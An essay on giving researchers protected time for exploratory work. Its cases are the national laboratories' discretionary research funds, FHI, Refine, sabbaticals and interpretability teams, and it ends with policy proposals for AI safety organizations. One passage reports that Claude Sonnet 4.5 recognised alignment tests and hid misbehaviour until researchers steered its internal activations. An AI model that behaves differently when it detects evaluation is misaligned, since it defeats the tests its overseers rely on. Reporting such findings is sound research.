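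The group's fusion research did not help to end the war. The United States first tested a full fusion weapon in 1952, after giving up on the wartime approach. Under the break-even calculation, the time horizon was far too short to justify the research. The research also occupied theorists when implosion was short of them and about to become essential.

Oppenheimer may still have made a reasonable choice. If ordered to do the calculations, Teller might have done them badly or left. By giving way, Oppenheimer lost the work of one small group but kept Teller available to advise on other problems. But that is a reason to retain a difficult and talented person, and it would have applied equally if Teller had chosen to work on something else.

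### How the national laboratories reserve money

Los Alamos is now one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are responsible for nuclear weapons research. All 17 have a Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) program, which sets aside part of the budget for research that the laboratory itself selects, much of it proposed by staff. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the program spent $1.01 billion, or 4.25 percent of the laboratories' total cost base, on 2,648 projects that year. The three weapons laboratories spent two-thirds of the money.

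Under the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025), Congress requires the department to give each national security laboratory between 5 and 7 percent of its national security funding for laboratory-directed research. The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* sets a general ceiling of 6 percent for contractor-run laboratories. The legal minimum is unusual, and it guards against the drift that March described. Until 2015 the national security laboratories had only a ceiling, so a director under pressure could have cut discretionary research to nothing.

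The money for Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) comes from a uniform surcharge on almost everything a laboratory does, including work for other agencies. Researchers with an LDRD project therefore have a budget to charge their hours to, whereas Google's employees just have permission to explore on top of a full workload.

Researchers compete for this protection. Under the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), the order that now governs the program, a "significant number" of projects should come from individual researchers or small teams. Peers or technical managers inside the laboratory review the proposals, and by law the director of a national security laboratory selects the work. Projects are normally small and last no more than 36 months. They can't supplement a task that already has funding, or depend on other money to reach their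 technical goals.

Until August 2026, the department also had to agree to each project before work began. Under the new order, federal site offices authorize a laboratory's program as a whole, and the laboratory must submit its plan for approval at least every five years. The project-by-project reviews probably stopped few projects. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, found that the department's reviews led to clarifications and small revisions but rarely kept a project from being funded.

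### How much of it is free

Staff come up with only some of the projects. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* calls its Exploratory Research category the most important channel for "purely bottom-up creativity". That category received $57 million, a quarter of the laboratory's funds for Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) and about 1.4 percent of its total costs. Larger projects that follow the laboratory's strategy received 36 percent of the LDRD funds. Director's Initiatives, which senior leaders champion and which don't have to compete with other proposals, received 22 percent.

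Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its money similarly. Its *LDRD Program Overview FY25* (2026) shows 38 percent going to 20 large strategic projects, 8 percent to a category for unconventional basic research, and 2 percent to one for ideas that might overturn a field. GAO found the same pattern in 2001, with the laboratories generally giving the least money to the riskiest work.

LDRD is therefore closer to an internal grant program than to percentage time. It also reaches a minority of staff. At the three weapons laboratories in fiscal 2015, LDRD paid for some part of 4,556 of 28,143 positions, according to Exchange Monitor's report on a later GAO audit. It paid for at least half of the person's time in only 1,015 positions, or 3.6 percent of the total.

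Livermore's leaders also spend a combined 3,000 hours a year reviewing proposals, about a year and a half of one person's working time. That is little time for a $177 million program, but it excludes the time researchers spend writing proposals, including rejected ones.

Some categories would suit an organization with little time. Livermore's feasibility studies last a year and can start at any point in the budget year. Los Alamos gives about $150,000 for 12-month "seedlings" that tackle the riskiest part of a new idea first. It also runs a two-stage program for more applied work, where teams have a year to show that an idea is feasible and then compete for a second year. Longer projects are usually limited to three years, which the HHMI results suggest may be too short for some research.

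### What the laboratories credit to the program

Both laboratories credit LDRD with far more than its share of the budget:

| Fiscal 2025 | Livermore | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| LDRD as a share of laboratory costs | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Papers | 38% | 38% |
| Patents | 61% | 29% |
| Postdoctoral researchers supported | 55% | 63% |
| Postdoctoral researchers hired as staff | 76% | 60% |

Livermore's figures can't establish its conclusion that LDRD contributes more per dollar than any other program at the laboratory. The rest of the budget mostly pays for maintaining the weapons stockpile, running large facilities and doing classified work that can't be published. LDRD pays for research, and Physics Today's *Scientists at US national labs thrive on discretionary funding* describes it as a way for researchers to publish in the open literature. Almost any unclassified research program would produce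 more papers per dollar than the laboratory as a whole. It would be useful to compare LDRD with unclassified research that managers assigned at the same laboratory.

The laboratories' method of assigning credit also favors the program. Livermore says a result has "LDRD roots" if it would not exist without at least one LDRD project. Other programs may have paid for most of the work, and they could claim the same patent by the same test. The test also depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the project, which an outsider would want to check.

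Postdoctoral researchers count as supported by LDRD if it covers at least 10 percent of their time, so a high share of those hired would have had LDRD support by chance alone. At Los Alamos, LDRD supported 61 percent of postdoctoral researchers over the five years to 2025 but 54 percent of those who became permanent staff, so people with LDRD support were slightly less likely to be hired. At Livermore, they were more likely to be hired in each of the five years. Selection effects could explain either result.

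The program as a whole has the same problem, because the laboratories award the money by competition. Livermore reports that 31 of its physicists were elected fellows of the American Physical Society over ten years, and that 30 of them had worked on LDRD projects early in their careers. That figure means little unless we know how many similar physicists also worked on LDRD projects but were never elected.

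Some of the counts are also so small that percentages based on them vary widely. The share of Los Alamos patents credited to LDRD fell from 54 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025, as the number of those patents fell from 14 to 9.

### Audits and the laboratories' reply

Auditors have worried that discretionary research at Livermore crowds out assigned work, the reverse of the problem at Google. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit of management of the laboratory directed research and development program* (1997) found that the laboratory generally followed the rules, but that the department and its contractor had in effect added $19 million to the $50 million a year of discretionary work, mostly at the expense of research the department had ordered. A later audit by the same office also found unauthorized research outside LDRD and the other approved channels, similar to 3M's bootlegging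 but on a larger scale. It put the total at $33.6 million for fiscal 1998 to 2000.

Later reviews were less critical. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program* (2014) made no recommendations, though the auditors had examined only 8 of 517 projects. In 2001 GAO checked 25 projects at five laboratories and found that all met the guidelines. It did complain that Congress couldn't judge the whole program's value, because some laboratories reported five performance measures and others more than a dozen.

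Laboratory officials told GAO that they disagreed about which measures to use. Many thought success stories were best, especially for basic research whose value might not be clear for a long time, and they argued that a failed project can answer a question that leads to a later breakthrough. Both points are fair, but success stories can't show when a program is doing badly. The department accepted GAO's recommendation, and the 2026 order calls for a shared set of measures. The measures that Livermore and Los Alamos publish are still mostly counts of papers, patents and people.

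The laboratories' better argument is about recruitment. Universities don't teach nuclear weapons science, so the weapons laboratories use open research to attract people who may later move to classified work. *Federal Research*, a GAO report from 2004, lends this some support. Managers at the four laboratories that mainly did weapons and environmental work called LDRD vital for recruiting and keeping top scientists, while managers at five laboratories under the department's Office of Science called it important but less vital. One would expect this difference if discretionary research matters most where the ordinary work is least attractive to scientists, though all of these managers were defending money they controlled.

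For fiscal 2000 only, Congress cut the ceiling on LDRD spending from 6 percent to 4. According to GAO, spending at the three weapons laboratories fell by 36 percent in a year, from $208 million to $132 million. Five other laboratories were already below the new ceiling, and their combined spending stayed at $60 million. (Idaho's laboratory lost most of its program, probably because Congress also barred the use of environmental cleanup funds.) If discretionary research produces as much as the laboratories say, papers, patents and hiring should have fallen at the weapons laboratories over the following years and held steady at the other five. GAO did not make that comparison. A one-year cut might have been too short to have a visible effect, since most projects ran for two or three years.

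The laboratories could run a better test with records they already have. Reviewers rank proposals every year, and proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff are probably similar in quality. Comparing the two groups over ten years would show what the funding added and how many of the rejected ideas went ahead anyway.

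## AI safety organizations: what has been tried and what is disputed

Most of the evidence on exploration time at AI safety organizations comes from people describing their own institute, program or leave. None of the cases had a comparison group, and most involve only a few people. But several of the people describing them thought advanced AI might arrive within a decade, a possibility that staff at 3M and Bell Labs did not have to plan around.

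### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with enough money to pay a few people for three years. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom calls it "a little space" for working full-time on big questions. He looked for very able people willing to work in areas with no clear method.

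Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's earliest hires, later wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The report describes a place that held very few planning meetings and cared little about credentials or academic fashion. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first major project was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. They produced what the grant required and kept some room for the questions that interested them more, much as Capecchi did with his NIH money.

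FHI's best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), began as the AI chapter of a book about threats to humanity's survival, which Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter grew until it became a book of its own. During that time, the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers. If a funder had held Bostrom to his original outline, he might have written only a chapter on AI. But Bostrom ran the institute, so the example is better evidence for giving a director freedom than for reserving staff time. The book also took five years, which is too long for anyone with a three-year horizon.

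The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak, and they could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy. In 2018 it won a grant of £13.3 million, but much of the money went unspent because the philosophy faculty limited hiring. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. The unspent grant supports this conclusion, though his own dependence on such funding may have biased him.

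The institute combined this freedom with little job security. Contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30 percent of the people it hired, while HHMI kept about 85 percent of its investigators at their first review, after five years. Manso's theory predicts that people on FHI's terms would stick to safe work. Sandberg thinks the short contracts instead let the institute take chances on unusual candidates and filtered out careerists. That could be right if FHI renewed people for their ideas rather than for how much they published, but Sandberg gives no figures on what the people who left had worked on.

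### Refine's search for new agendas

*How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, argued that the field needed far more approaches to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Most mentors were steering newcomers toward a few existing approaches. That year, Conjecture's Refine program instead paid five people for three months to develop their own research ideas.

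Refine aimed to create researchers with agendas radically different from the established ones. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organizer reports that none of the five participants met this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different. A third was still forming an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help build up the field, and the fifth wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the program and had gained more from it than they would have from their next-best option.

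Zero out of five is disappointing, but it is weak evidence. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would still fail about a third of the time. The organizer also wrote the assessment within weeks of the program's end, too early to judge what the participants' ideas might become.

Refine's organizer blames its design more than the idea of free time. Refine advertised on one community's websites and chat groups, so it attracted similar people and had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. It also spent too little time at the start on the state of the field and on finding holes in existing models of the problem.

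The organizer also came to doubt the goal. People trained to look for new directions must work out for themselves what would solve alignment. That approach might make sense with plenty of time, or for someone with no plan. The organizer had a plan and decided to work on it instead of running a second cohort.

### Two people who took leave

Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (2023), he announced about three months away to explore working on AI safety directly. He planned to start with safety standards that AI companies might agree to follow. He thought AI capable of transforming the world could arrive within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50 percent. When a reader asked if he was switching from a marathon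 to a sprint, he replied that he didn't expect to work longer hours and that timelines were only part of his reason for the change.

After the leave, Open Philanthropy made Holden Karnofsky its director of AI strategy. He did not yet want to join or start another organization. Nine months later he left for the Carnegie Endowment, as Berger (2024) reports in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He then went to Anthropic, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its own models.

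The subject he chose for a three-month leave became his work for years. The leave may not have caused this, because he and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him. His wife is president and co-founder of Anthropic. He disclosed this conflict of interest and said it might limit his role in setting standards.

Open Philanthropy had someone ready to take over as chief executive, since Alexander Berger had already run it alone during Karnofsky's parental leave. Replacing Karnofsky as a manager was harder. Ajeya Cotra, who had reported to him, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his departure left her without anyone in leadership who had the time and background to argue with her about her work. She had spent most of her first six or seven years there on research, then took over grants for technical AI safety in late 2023. She wanted to understand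 each line of research well enough to defend it against critics, which is a slow way to make grants. She felt alone and struggled with hiring and managing.

In September 2024, after eight years, Cotra took four months off. She started a shared house, began exercising (a habit that later lapsed), helped with a conference and wrote essays, most of them unpublished. She also thought about why the job had gone badly. She planned to become an independent writer, but returned to help a new director understand the organization's AI work. In 2025 she worked more than she had just before the leave, and the work felt easier. She later joined METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

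Cotra gives much of the credit to her new manager and to work that fitted into a larger plan. That is consistent with the studies of recovery, in which most of the relief disappeared when people returned to their old duties. Changing her role without a leave might have helped nearly as much. But she had considered quitting instead, and she is glad she didn't make that decision while worn out.

### Two weeks or two months

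Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that it learned little in the first six months about whether the technique would work as hoped. It had measured how accurately autoencoders reproduced the model's activity, when it should have checked whether they helped with a practical task. This was the team's main line of research, so researchers can lose months on their main work as well as in free time.

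The team now sets a time limit on open-ended exploration, aiming for two weeks. Researchers follow their curiosity but stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the deadline, they look for an objective test of their idea, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. For example, they might predict that a certain change inside the model will alter its behavior. They may choose the test after forming the idea, but if they can't find one, they should move on. The team allows one extension, which also has a deadline. Anyone who goes through several rounds without a result should consider more focused work for a while.

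Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores for longer. In one project, researchers wanted to know what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have produced nothing if it had started from a test.

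Another project by Lindsey's team at Anthropic solved an urgent problem. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When the team altered the model's internal activity so that it treated the tests as real use, misbehavior reappeared in about 8 percent of cases.

DeepMind's researchers attribute this success to unusually good judgment and to early access to new models, about which almost any investigation reveals something new. They don't expect most readers to have either advantage. They also don't report how many two-week explorations succeeded or how many of the longer ones at Anthropic failed, so the two approaches are hard to compare.

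### What staff can expect now

None of the people in these cases mentions a written rule that gives all staff regular sabbaticals or a share of their time for exploration. Few safety organizations seem to publish such a rule, and the freedom people describe mostly depends on their team, manager or funder.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers' freedom to explore has shifted between types of employer. In the early 2010s, companies such as DeepMind attracted researchers with more resources and dedicated research time than universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, could do research with no commercial use there, but thinks that would be harder now. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to offer something closer to academic freedom.

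A company can restrict exploration without reducing the time researchers have for it. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A free day each week would be less useful to researchers under those constraints.

### How much time forecasters expect

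Some forecasters' timelines have become much shorter during 2026. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a small survey of how people used Anthropic's models. METR then got access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

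Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, was "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's forecast seems to have changed, since Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu has a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades."

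Even Erdil therefore sees a one-in-five chance of having only about two years. Two years is enough for many two-month tests but not for a book like Bostrom's, while the median forecast would leave time for both. Forecasts could easily differ this much among colleagues at the same organization.

A particular discovery may also stop being useful before or after these dates. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor, and faster progress brings that successor sooner. But AI systems might keep using a theoretical result long after they have surpassed the people who found it.

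### The case against reserving time

Exploration often pays off too slowly. Hilton told Transformer that people who expect powerful AI within two years may feel they can't spare the time even to write papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If so, the four or five years that HHMI investigators needed would be too long. His comparison is a weaker argument against a two-week exploration.

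AI safety work that people already know how to do is also understaffed. When Karnofsky announced his leave, Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's funders, wrote that people with such knowledge of AI safety were in "shockingly short supply" and that the need was urgent. An organization that gives its few experts a free day loses a day of testing, monitoring or supervision that nobody else can do. Similarly, Teller's fusion research at Los Alamos occupied theorists when the implosion project needed them.

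How much an organization loses by giving staff free days depends on how useful the known work they would otherwise do is. A shortage of staff on a monitoring system that works is a good reason to cancel free days, but a shortage on a method that will fail anyway is not. People inside a project may be poor judges of which situation they are in.

Researchers given free time can also stray from its purpose. The DeepMind team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are drawn to intellectually satisfying techniques when simpler ones would do. It warns that exploration without a deadline can use up many months. Refine's participants, by contrast, were free to be as unconventional as they liked, but those who settled on research projects chose ones fairly close to what others were doing.

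### The case for it

Adding staff to existing projects won't help if their methods can't do what the organization needs. The DeepMind team concluded that it was still far from its original goal, a nearly complete account of how a model works. Anthropic's alignment tests had stopped working, so assigning everyone to run more of them would have produced uninformative results. Curiosity led researchers there to a partial remedy.

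Some alignment researchers object to judging research by its likely payoff at all. They argue that the most important discoveries come from a wish to understand something, and that nobody can predict their uses. Others answer that most progress is incremental, and that many small improvements could substantially reduce the risk even if nobody solves alignment as a whole. The second group could still support two-week explorations, but would have little reason to fund five years of theory.

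Forecasts can also be wrong, as Patel's quick change of mind shows. The error in that case was expecting too much time, so it doesn't by itself justify slow projects. But if Erdil's median date is right, an organization that drops every project that won't produce results until after 2028 would have spent years without developing new methods, and some of the people who wanted to develop them would have left.

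When a field pursues only a few research agendas, many teams also risk failing for the same reason. Transformer describes a field in which a few donors fund much of the work, and researchers often live with, date and befriend one another. It argues that research therefore gathers in a few small clusters, and that people can mistake groupthink for truth. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the donors it discusses.) If ten teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. That chance falls to at most 20 percent if all ten depend on the same assumption and it has a 20 percent chance of being true.

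Protected time reduces this risk only if researchers use it to try different things. Researchers who read the same forum and have the same friends may all explore the same new idea. Refine's organizer came to think that recruiting from other fields was necessary, and protected time can't substitute for that.

Exhaustion may make people's decisions worse, which would matter a lot for someone like Cotra, whose program for measuring what AI agents can do made $25 million in grants. Her account doesn't suggest that she chose badly while she was tired, and the studies of sabbaticals measured stress and burnout but not judgment. The argument is plausible, but it supports rest and a manageable workload rather than protected research time, because a day set aside for research is still a day of work.

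### Handing unfinished work to AI

All of this assumes that people must finish the research they start. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AIs could take over unfinished agendas, even ones that would take humans decades. An incomplete theory would let people ask an AI for something specific instead of relying more on its judgment about what to study. Nesov has in mind fields such as decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. More practical work, such as interpretability, is more likely to be useful soon without AIs to finish it.

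Commenters on the essay asked who would make the AI systems do the work. If the leading companies control most of the computing power, their managers may ignore agendas they don't respect, so researchers should spend time making their ideas credible to those companies. Another commenter replied that outsiders could buy access to a public model. That works only if companies sell models nearly as good as the ones they use themselves. It might also fail if progress becomes so fast that a delay of a few months puts outsiders far behind.

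One commenter thought that short timelines cut the value of long-term research to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Time spent on theory also takes researchers away from work on existing systems or policy. The theory might be wrong, and handing it over could then entrench a bad idea. Researchers who have invested years in such work also have a motive to believe that it will still matter.

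Another question is whether to trust the AI that takes over. People who can't tell good alignment research from bad could receive a finished theory and be unable to use it safely. A partial agenda would be most valuable if it included ways to check the answer, such as a precise definition of success, examples that any solution must handle, or known reasons earlier attempts failed.

Nesov's argument is therefore stronger for some kinds of exploration than for others. Three months spent making a vague problem precise may produce something useful even if the problem remains unsolved, whereas half-working code may save a future AI system only an afternoon of work. Cotra makes the related point that people should start now on things that will take a long time however capable AI becomes, such as building physical infrastructure for defense against biological threats or getting governments used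 to the idea of a treaty.

### Which timelines to plan for

People who take short AI timelines seriously often argue for planning for them even if they are unlikely, because fewer people would be working on the problem and the danger would be greater. The DeepMind team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, since it considers those scenarios the most important to influence. Forethought, a research organization, disputes this as a general rule in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given timeline turns out to be true, and compares timelines in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045.

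A later date gives people more time to gather money, train researchers and improve their understanding. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources by roughly two to six.

Forethought's two estimators also judged that a future without an AI takeover would be 29 and 54 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By that reasoning, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend large sums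 usefully in so little time. They should therefore plan for dates closer to 2035.

These percentages are uncertain because the estimators describe several of their inputs as guesses they can't explain, and their figures for the value of the future in the 2027 scenario differ almost fivefold. They say a slightly different model, or another attempt on a different day, could reverse the ranking. The note also deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, and METR's November estimate is a reason to give the early dates more weight than in January.

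If Forethought is right, a funder could reasonably pay for several years of slow research while an experienced researcher concentrates on the next two years. But the advice for researchers is about which scenario to prepare for. Preparing for 2027 may still require exploration if nobody has an adequate method for it, and a funder planning for 2035 could spend everything on established methods.

### If AI agents do the exploring

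AI agents can now do much of the work that makes exploration time-consuming. If an agent cuts a two-month test to a week of a researcher's time, the break-even horizon for someone working alone falls from a year to six weeks. Few people would need special permission for a test like that.

OpenAI tried something like this on a large scale in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. OpenAI didn't have to decide which few hundred problems were worth trying, whereas a mathematician who spent one working day on each would need about 17 years to look at them all.

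This makes reserved time look less necessary, at least for questions that somebody has already stated clearly, as many in mathematics are. METR's estimate of faster progress also applies to well-specified tasks. But in alignment, people disagree about what a solution would look like, and Refine's participants found it hard to come up with a new approach in three months. Researchers' free hours may now be most useful for turning a vague worry into a task that an agent can attempt. Hamming's Friday afternoons are a closer model for that than a side project that takes a fifth of the week.

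Checking the answers takes time too. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Safety research seldom has anything as reliable as a proof checker. An agent that ran 4,000 experiments on model behavior might return hundreds of interesting patterns, and someone would have to check which were real. The DeepMind team's objective tests would help, but people would still have to choose tests that measure what they care about.

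Choosing research questions may not remain a human task for long, since an AI system that has read the whole field might propose better experiments than a tired researcher would. But if people can't yet verify that an AI system shares their goals, they have a reason to keep deciding what it should investigate, even if it would choose more efficiently. Nesov gives a similar reason for leaving AI systems written agendas.

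One commenter on Nesov's essay suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy. Suppose a two-month test will take only one month if the researcher waits half a year. On the numbers in the theory section, a researcher working alone gains as much by waiting as by testing now. If the result would change how a team of ten works, testing now is better by 9 units, because all ten would otherwise spend longer on the old method. Waiting therefore makes the most sense for engineering-heavy projects whose results few others would use.

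Assigned work can displace exploration even when exploration takes very little effort. A researcher whose agent saves a day a week can spend that day on a new question or on more of the work a manager is waiting for. March's argument about drift applies as much as it did before agents existed.

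## How an organization or funder could reserve the time

Suppose a safety organization with 20 researchers reserves 10 percent of their time, or 24 person-months a year. It could give everyone half a day a week, or it could release two people at a time for two months each. The second option provides 12 blocks a year, so each researcher would get a turn about every 20 months.

Both arrangements take the same number of hours but produce results at different times. On half a day a week, a two-month test takes 20 months, so nobody finishes one in the first year. With blocks, the first two people finish after two months, and the organization has 12 completed tests by the end of the year. Half-days suit questions that fit into an afternoon, like Hamming's about what was worth working on, and tests that an AI agent can run between one Friday and the next. Blocks suit work that needs a new skill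 or long concentration, and the evidence from university breaks weakly supports this.

If each of the 12 blocks in a year has a 10 percent chance of producing a valuable finding, the organization can expect 1.2 findings a year, but it has a 28 percent chance (0.9 to the power 12) of getting none. If the chance per block were only 2 percent, it would get none in 78 percent of years. A year with no findings therefore favors the lower figure by less than three to one, and two in a row favor it by nearly eight to one.

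Even the more pessimistic figure might be good enough. By the theory section's numbers, a test that could triple the output of ten people is worth running with a year left if its chance of success is above 1 percent. At 1 percent, 89 percent of years would pass without a success, so an organization that cancels the time after one such year is mostly reacting to luck.

The evidence doesn't show that 10 percent is the right amount, but the bandit results support exploring early. Doubling the reserve to 24 blocks in the first year would reduce the chance of finding nothing to 8 percent, if the extra ideas were as good as the first 12. However, four people would be away at any time instead of two.

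### A 20 percent scheme that people used

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, borrows scientists from universities to help run its programs. To recruit them, it lets them continue their own research for up to 50 of the year's 250 working days. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Independent Research and Development Program* (2012) reports that 314 staff made trips under the scheme in 2010, at a cost of about $1.8 million, and that nine of them exceeded the 50 days.

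Atlassian's developers, by contrast, hardly used their 20 percent time. NSF's participants had a written plan that a supervisor had approved, the days counted as official duties, and most people left town to use them. They also had their own laboratories to go to, which is a stronger reason to take the time than a vague wish to try something. NSF is therefore a good example of reserved time that people used, but much of their work was presumably a continuation of what they were already doing rather than exploration.

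They took the time in short pieces. More than half of the trips lasted three working days or less, including travel, and one person went home 40 times in a year. The auditors suggested fewer, longer trips. An organization could set a minimum block of, say, two weeks, and let people save up shorter entitlements until they reach it.

Some software companies hold hackathons, where employees drop their normal work for a few days to build something new. *Improving Productivity through Corporate Hackathons* (Moe, Ulfsnes and colleagues, 2021) compared two firms. At the first, which had 50 employees, almost everyone joined one event a year. People enjoyed working with new colleagues, but some projects ended because there was no plan to continue them, and one participant complained about not being allowed to keep working on a project. At the second, a financial software firm, permanent employees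 could continue their projects in their 20 percent time. Only about a fifth of staff attended its voluntary events, and the organizers thought stressed teams might be staying away.

If exploration time is voluntary, it can easily go to whoever is least busy, which is a reason to rotate blocks of it through the whole staff by default. Managers could instead give the time to a few people with a record of good ideas, but their choices will probably reflect what they already believe, and everyone else loses the chance to change their mind about their own work.

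### Approval, money and cover

The University of California asks applicants for a research sabbatical to describe the project's history and progress so far, according to UCLA's *Synopsis of Academic Personnel Manual Section 740*. That suits a professor who wants a term to finish a book, but someone with a three-day-old idea has no history to describe. For exploration, a one-page notice would be enough if it gave the question, the first test, and the result that would make the researcher stop. A manager could object on stated grounds, such as security or a conflict of interest, but not because the idea seems unpromising. The organization would waste some blocks of time, but it would also test ideas that its managers would have rejected, which is much of the reason to protect the time.

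The researcher should know the review date from the start. The University of California requires a report within 90 days of return that compares the results with what the applicant expected and explains any change of plan. At UCLA, the report also goes into the file for the professor's next promotion or merit raise. The comparison is worth copying, but putting it in the promotion file is riskier because it brings back the penalty for early failure that Manso warns against. An organization could let people cite their successes at promotion time and keep the failures in a research log.

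In AI research, free time without computing power may be nearly useless. A fixed computing allowance that nobody has to justify would cover small tests, and researchers would ask a manager for anything larger. NSF had no limit on travel spending, and individual bills ran from about $225 to $45,000. Its Office of Inspector General proposed a cap that people could exceed only with higher-level approval, and the same rule would work for computing.

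Arranging cover for absent staff is the step organizations are most likely to skip. If two of 20 researchers are always away, a realistic plan assigns work for 18. The Durfee Foundation, according to its *Funders' Guide to Creating a Sabbatical Program* (2018), requires existing staff to stand in for an absent director and pays them a little extra. It also turns away organizations with fewer than five full-time staff because it found the absence too stressful for them. A research team of three could have the same trouble, and might do better with short blocks in which everyone explores at once and assigned work stops.

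### What may suspend the time

An organization that monitors dangerous systems may sometimes have to interrupt a block of protected time. Whether the time stays protected depends on the rule for interruptions, since someone can nearly always describe a deadline as urgent.

Medical research has a strict version in NIH's career development awards, which require most recipients to spend at least 75 percent of a full-time job on their research and training, according to NIH's *Clarifying Percent Effort and Support for Career Development (K) Award Recipients* (2026). A hospital may top up the recipient's salary but may not attach duties that interfere with the award's goals. Recipients can ask to reduce the protected share, but Stanford's *NIH K Awards* says NIH usually agrees only for personal, health or family reasons, not so they can do other research or see more patients. There is an exception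 late in the award for recipients who win their own research grant. During an approved reduction, NIH does not change the rest of the research budget and may extend the award, according to its *Career Award (K) Policy Update* (2018).

The University of California gives more weight to the employer's needs, normally granting leave only when the absence won't disrupt teaching or other vital work. It lets professors carry unused credit forward, up to a limit. Durfee, by contrast, withdraws the award from directors who don't start their sabbatical within a year, except in rare cases, reasoning that no time is ever truly convenient.

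A safety organization could combine these. The director could suspend blocks for a named emergency, such as a serious flaw in a model already in use, but would have to put the reason and an end date in writing. An ordinary product launch or paper deadline would not qualify. Researchers would get the lost weeks back on a fixed new date, and any suspension longer than a month would need the board's agreement.

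Carrying the time forward makes up for only part of the loss, because the findings still arrive later. A board could also set a yearly minimum, as Congress does for research at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Writing it into contracts

Arling, Burgman and colleagues (2025) recommend that every temporary contract in European particle physics include time for projects the researcher chooses outside their main focus. Their white paper, *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update*, suggests up to 20 percent, which is nearly five months of a two-year contract. They argue that most early-career contracts pay for full-time work on one project and leave no time for anything else.

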